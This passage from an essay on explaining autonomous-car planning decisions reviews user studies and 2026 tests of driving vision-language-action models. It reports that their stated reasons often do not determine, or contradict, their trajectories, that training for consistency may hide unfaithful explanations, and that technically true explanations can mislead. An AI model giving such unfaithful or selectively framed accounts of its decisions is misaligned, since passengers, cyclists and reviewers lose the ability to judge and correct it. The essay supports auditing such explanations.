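The score is high when one objective gains and the other loses. It is low when both suffer equally, which may simply mean that the copy had too little to learn from. The paper prints $\Delta R^1$ in both terms by mistake. Its scores for the running robot leave out the weights that the other two robots' scores include, so the scores are not comparable across robots.

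The method explains a copy, which may differ from the original program. With equal weights, the copy trained on all the recordings scored 10 per cent lower on speed than the original. This gap is smaller than the changes described above, but large enough to make smaller effects doubtful. With three quarters of the weight on speed, leaving out any one cluster changed the running robot's scores by no more than 5 per cent, so there was little to explain. The method also needs a new copy for every cluster. For a car that had learned to overtake from experience, it might still show that hanging back before pulling out protects cyclists but takes longer, information that is missing from the lists of injuries, seconds and offences used so far.

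### When a constraint or a priority order decided

An explanation that says an alternative was "not worth" it is false if the planner never weighed that alternative. Suppose one car follows the cyclist because its planner counts each second over the line as costing 5 cents, while another follows because its planner treats the line as a constraint. If following took more than 90 seconds, only the first car would cross. A passenger in the second car who is told that it weighed the options will therefore wrongly expect it to pull out in slow traffic.

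When a constraint decided, the explanation should name the limit and how far the alternative exceeds it. It should also give the plan the car would have chosen without the constraint. With a ban on crossing the line and a limit of 0.5 serious injuries per million manoeuvres, it could read:

> The car is following the cyclist because its rules do not allow it to cross a solid line. Without that rule, it would have crossed the line and passed the cyclist with a wide gap, saving 50 seconds but adding 0.1 serious injuries per million such manoeuvres. Squeezing past inside the lane would cause 2.0 injuries per million, above the limit of 0.5.

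If the passenger asks about partly crossing the line, the answer has to say that Plan D breaks the ban and also exceeds the injury limit, at 1.2 injuries per million, so it would be ruled out even without the ban. It also helps to say whether the limit comes from the law or the manufacturer, so that the passenger knows where to complain.

In a priority order, the explanation should name the highest-ranked value that separates the two plans. Suppose safety comes first, with any risk up to 0.5 counting as safe enough, then legality, then time:

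> Following the cyclist and crossing with a wide gap were both safe enough. The car is following because that is legal and crossing is not. The 50 seconds did not affect the choice, because legality ranks above time.

The passenger needs the last sentence to understand that no delay, however long, would have changed the plan. They also need to know what level of risk counts as safe enough.

Winikoff and colleagues word the explanation differently for each kind of ranking. If quality always comes first, the agent reports that the shop has the best coffee and that quality is the most important attribute. If other attributes together can override quality, it may report that it chose the kitchen despite the poorer coffee, because the kitchen was cheaper and closer. This difference can help someone check a planner. If an explanation from a car that supposedly ranks safety first includes "despite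 the poorer safety", either the ranking is not strict or the explanation is wrong.

Many planners apply limits first and weights afterwards, and an explanation should follow the same order, first listing the plans the limits removed and then comparing the rest. The program must keep the limits in place when it searches for alternatives. For example, with $p$ at 5 cents, a search for a delay of at most 9 seconds that ignored the injury limit of 0.5 would produce plan D. The passenger would then be told that the planner had compared plan D with the others, when it had excluded it. With the limit in place, the program finds no such plan, so it can correctly report that no permitted manoeuvre would have been that quick.

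## Checking that the explanation is true and that people understand it

An explanation can be unfaithful, meaning that the considerations it gives did not produce the choice. It can also be faithful but leave readers unable to tell whether the plan suits them. These failures need separate tests. A survey might find that passengers understand the sentence "the time saved is not worth the added risk", but the explanation is still unfaithful if the planner treated the solid line as a constraint rather than weighing time against risk. A printout of the planner's whole calculation would be faithful, but few passengers could use it.

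### Judging a plan with and without an explanation

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge a plan. They recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded seven who gave invalid answers to control questions. Each of the other 99 received a set of preferences in dollars, such as $1 for each second of travel. They then decided whether each of three routes proposed by a delivery robot was the best available by those preferences, which gave 297 answers. Half of the test cases used the best route. In the rest, the planner had used different weights, drawn at random.

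All 99 participants saw the route on a map, with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also received explanations that compared the route with one to three alternatives. Their odds of judging correctly (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 3.8 times those of the other 49 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12).

The paper also describes people with explanations as "3.8 times more likely to be correct", which confuses odds with probability. The fitted statistical model gives the probabilities for a typical participant and a typical question:

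$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.75\,+\,1.34E\,-\,1.01M)}}$$

$E$ is 1 if the participant received explanations, and $M$ is 1 if the route did not fit the assigned preferences. Each is 0 otherwise.

| Robot's route | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the preferences | 68% | 89% |
| Does not fit | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, a typical participant accepted 68 per cent of suitable routes and 56 per cent of unsuitable ones, so could hardly tell them apart. With explanations, the figures were 89 and 25 per cent. Participants were about equally confident in both kinds of case, so their confidence did not indicate when they were wrong. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

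This is the best evidence that explanations by trade-offs help people, but the design has limits. Because the researchers assigned numerical preferences, participants could do the task by arithmetic. A passenger in a real car isn't given these numbers, and may never have thought about how much a second over a solid line matters to them. The participants were also experienced online workers who had passed a test on applying such preferences.

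The experiment also does not show which part of the explanation helped. Participants without explanations had to find better routes on the map themselves, while the others received alternatives with all the figures. A table of alternatives might have worked as well as sentences, and a third group given only the table could have tested this.

### Predicting the next decision

Researchers can also test understanding by asking people what the machine would do next. Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, excluding those who took less than three minutes or more than thirty. Participants read a robot's judgement of the trolley problem, with an explanation based on deontology, utilitarianism or the do-no-harm principle. About half of the participants for each principle read a contrastive version, which also covered the other option.

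They then read about a different dilemma, in which a man can stop the trolley only by pushing someone off a bridge, and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts. Those who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing than those who had read the deontological one. The robot had approved of pulling the lever in both groups, so people had evidently taken in its reason as well as its verdict.

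But the deontological explanation stated only that pulling a lever is "not inherently bad". To predict the verdict on pushing, participants had to guess, probably from their own morality, that the modeller had marked pushing as bad. The study therefore shows that people can recognise a type of principle, which is easier than predicting how a modeller scored a new action. Krarup and colleagues also caution that they tested only a few principles on one new dilemma.

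The contrastive versions tended to have a stronger effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. Krarup and colleagues suggest that readers may supply the contrast themselves.

Asking passengers to predict what the car behind the cyclist will do would be a good test, because they don't have to adopt assigned preferences. Suppose the car has stayed behind. Passengers who read that the time saved was "not worth" the risk should expect the car to cross after a long enough delay, while those who read that its rules forbid crossing should not. If both groups make the same prediction, the wording has failed to convey the difference between the two reasons.

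### What people prefer and what they trust

Most other studies ask people which explanations they like. In the coffee survey described earlier, people preferred explanations that combined beliefs with valuings. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports a similar survey about a phone assistant that buys its owner a bus ticket, although the owner usually walks or cycles home. (BDI agents are programs built from beliefs, desires and intentions.) Participants, many of them students, ranked five explanations made up of different elements.

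| Element of the explanation | Example | Effect on the odds that people preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing | The bus is fastest, and speed matters most to you | 11 times as high |
| Belief | No bicycle was available | 2.3 times as high |
| Desire | I want to allow you to catch the bus | 1.7 times as high |
| Link to a later step | You need a ticket to take the bus | about a third as high |

Only one explanation contained a link, and it was also the longest, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link. The favourite explanation combined beliefs and valuings and was longer than those with only one of them, so brevity alone does not explain people's preferences.

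The fact that people like explanations that include valuings is not evidence that the valuings are true. Participants would probably have liked the explanation about speed just as much if the assistant had actually bought the ticket because the bus company paid it to. A company that wants approval could add a valuing to every explanation, whatever its planner had calculated.

Winikoff's 2026 study went further and measured trust. He used two systems, a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations each. Participants received a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing those from people who failed attention checks or answered questions about trust inconsistently.

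Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the median trust rating for the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, it was 3.67 and 3.17. But people preferred the contrastive version in only two of the six situations. They preferred the full version in two others and had no significant preference in the remaining two. Ratings of explanation quality did not differ significantly in any of the six situations.

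Surprisingly, in two of the six situations, people who received no explanation were more likely than those who received full explanations to believe that the system had done the right thing. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations reduce confidence. People who received contrastive explanations did not differ significantly in this belief from those who received none.

He also found a likely reason why a contrastive explanation can disappoint. One explanation compared flipping the pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, but did not mention that the pancake was ready to flip. Someone who had not thought of tossing it may have wanted to know that. He recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

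More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Winikoff describes his systems as trustworthy, so his study cannot show whether an explanation would have warned people about a bad decision. The experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues is more informative on this point, because participants should have rejected the routes in half of its cases. Winikoff also cites a driving study by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding but helped people assign responsibility for a collision or near miss.

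### Driving models that state reasons in words

Faithfulness is fairly easy to test in a planner with an explicit cost function. An engineer can change one stated reason, run the planner again and see whether the plan changes as the explanation implies. Testing is harder with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and produces both a trajectory and a text, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". Nobody has written down how the model weighs safety, efficiency and legal compliance, so the text can only be checked against the model's behaviour.

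In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four such models. They altered each model's text, for example by swapping left and right, and let the model produce a new trajectory from the same images. Any change of wording can disturb a trajectory slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

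They also checked the unaltered output, by counting how often a trajectory ended on the side that the text had named.

| Model | Trajectory ended on the stated side | Largest effect of changing the text's meaning, as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 scenes | 10% |
| ORION | too few scenes | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 scenes | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 scenes | 19% |

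AutoVLA's text nearly always matched the direction of the manoeuvre, but changing the text's meaning affected the trajectory less than deleting the text did. The text therefore describes the manoeuvre well but does little to determine it. In NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models, by contrast, the text has some influence on the trajectory but predicted the direction no better than chance.

*VLADriveBench* (2026) reports the same contrast between ORION and Alpamayo-1.5. ORION's text matched its actions well but did not cause them, while Alpamayo-1.5's text matched its actions poorly but did affect them. Reviewers therefore need to check both that an explanation matches the manoeuvre and that altering the text changes the manoeuvre. A reviewer who made only one of these checks would approve ORION on the first or Alpamayo-1.5 on the second.

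The coin-toss result may underrate the Alpamayo models. If a car moves slightly left within its lane on a road that bends right, its trajectory can still end on the right. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, point out that an ordinary curve can look like a lane change unless the trajectory is measured relative to the lane. They examined 150 outputs of Alpamayo-1.5 by hand, first checking whether each stated reason was accurate, safe and coherent. Fifty failed this check, mostly because the text described something the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. In 26 of the other 100, the trajectory contradicted the text.

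These contradictions are useful warnings because seven of the 26 contradictory trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones. Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety, so the rates do not apply to ordinary driving. Another limitation is that one person labelled most of the examples. The stated reasons were also least reliable for the manoeuvres that the car behind the cyclist would use to overtake. Only 16 of 42 reasons for changing lanes and 3 of 10 for accelerating to overtake met the three criteria, compared with 61 of 75 for keeping to the lane.

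A model can also describe a danger correctly but barely react to it. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed a stationary vehicle eight metres ahead of a simulated car driven by Alpamayo-1.5. When they turned the vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the distance the car planned to travel changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the camera images, so this test does not isolate the influence of the text. But when they swapped only the texts between real driving scenes, speed and braking changed less than when they removed any other input they tested.

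The car's own recent speed had by far the largest effect, and removing it changed the planned speed and braking about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. A faithful explanation would therefore often have been that the car was continuing at roughly its recent speed, no matter how alarming an obstacle the text described. The model could brake, since the share of trajectories that hit an obstacle fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent when Cercola and colleagues steered its output using the obstacle's exact position.

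*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites a test of Alpamayo-R1 in which small changes to the images altered the car's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while its stated reasons stayed the same. A model that understands the causes in a traffic scene may also still drive poorly. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, 2026) found no statistical correlation across models between answering questions about these causes and predicting accurate trajectories.

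Developers can train models to make their text and actions agree, but agreement does not prove that the text is faithful. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves a model's decisions from reasoning that reflects how it makes them, in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* They compared Alpamayo models before and after further training on 200 scenes and found that trajectories often improved even where the stated reasons stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model with rewards for consistency between the scene, the reasons and the action. The model became more consistent and responded better to rare situations.

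Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still produce fully consistent text while computing its action in some other way. Training for consistency could make unfaithful explanations harder to detect, because it removes the contradictions that would expose them.

### How accurate explanations mislead

An explanation can contain only true statements and still lead the reader to the wrong judgement. The easiest way to do this is to compare the chosen plan only with a much worse one, such as plan D in the earlier example. Suppose a second over the line costs 5 cents, and an hour is worth $36 to the passenger instead of $18. At these prices, crossing with a wide gap (80 cents) is better for her than following (90 cents). But if the explanation compares following only with plan D ($2.03), she will wrongly conclude that the car was right to follow.

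An explanation can also be falsely precise. If a second over the line costs 1 cent, the car crosses with a wide gap, and the explanation gives the added risk as 0.1 serious injuries per million manoeuvres. But the choice would change if plan C's risk were just above 0.33 per million instead of the estimated 0.30. The explanation should give the margin of error and say that the choice depends on it. The wording also matters, since "0.1 more injuries per million" and "half as much risk again" describe the same difference.

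A broad measure can hide the choice that people would dispute. Suppose a manoeuvre saves time, lowers the passenger's risk by 0.1 per million and raises the cyclist's by the same amount. A planner that adds the two risks into one measure of safety would explain the manoeuvre by saying "This saves time without reducing safety." The sum is correct, but the explanation omits that risk has moved from the passenger to the cyclist, which the cyclist would want to know.

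The phrase "not worth it" can mislead because it suggests that somebody considered the trade-off. According to Mone and colleagues, experts who train programs with several objectives almost always choose the weights by trial and error. If engineers adjusted a weight until the car drove smoothly, nobody may have decided that fifty seconds were worth less than the added risk. In that case, the explanation should include how the weight was chosen.

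Explanations written after the event carry a further risk, since a person or a language model can invent a plausible reason for almost any manoeuvre. But a late explanation can be sound if it relies on records made at the time. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, describe a program that answers questions from an agent's log. In their example, a household robot orders beer online, and its owner asks why it did not fetch one from the fridge. The program works in four steps:

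1. It finds the routine that led to the order.
2. It finds the most similar routine that would have fetched a beer.
3. It lists the conditions that only the second routine needed, here that the fridge contained beer.
4. It searches the log backwards for the last event that made this condition false, which is the moment the robot registered that the beer had run out.

Anyone can check the answer against the log. The method works when the rejected alternative was impossible. It would not explain why the car rejected plan C, which was possible but scored worse, unless the log also contained the plans the planner compared and their scores.

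### A procedure for an outside reviewer

A reviewer who wants to check a company's explanations needs these records for each decision:

- the version of the planner, with its weights, limits and priority order, and a history of who changed them and why;
- what the software took to be true at that moment, such as the cyclist's speed and the type of line, with the sensor data behind it;
- every plan the planner considered, with its measures and their margins of error, including plans that a limit removed;
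- the explanation as the passenger received it, the time the program produced it, and the settings it used to pick the alternative;
- for a vision-language-action model, a copy of the model, all its inputs, the text, the trajectory and the random numbers it used.

With these records, the reviewer can proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the cases.** The reviewer, and not the company, should draw a random sample and add cases that led to complaints or lay close to a flip point. If one explanation in ten is false, a random sample of 30 will include at least one false explanation with a probability of 96 per cent.
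2. **Replay each decision.** Given the recorded inputs, the planner should choose the same plan again. If it does not, the records are incomplete, and the reviewer cannot confirm the explanation.
3. **Recalculate the explanation.** The figures should match the records, and the company should have to justify any alternative other than the next cheapest permitted plan.
4. **Change the stated reasons.** If a second over the line really costs 5 cents, the car should follow the cyclist when the expected delay is 80 seconds and cross when it is 100. If it still follows at ten minutes, the line is probably a constraint, and "not worth it" was false. With a vision-language-action model, the reviewer should alter the meaning of the text, use a paraphrase as a control, and remove the named object from the images. The reviewer should also compare the stated manoeuvre with the trajectory, measured against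 the lane.
5. **Change something irrelevant.** The colour of the cyclist's jacket in good light, for example, should not affect the plan.
6. **Test the explanation on readers.** Passengers and cyclists should receive the company's explanation, a plain table of the nearest alternatives, or neither. The reviewer then asks them to predict what the car would do in a new situation and to judge whether several plans fit a stated set of preferences. Some of the plans should not fit. The reviewer should count correct answers and leave ratings of trust aside. If readers of the explanation accept more of the suitable plans but also more of the unsuitable ones, it has made them more agreeable without helping them to judge.
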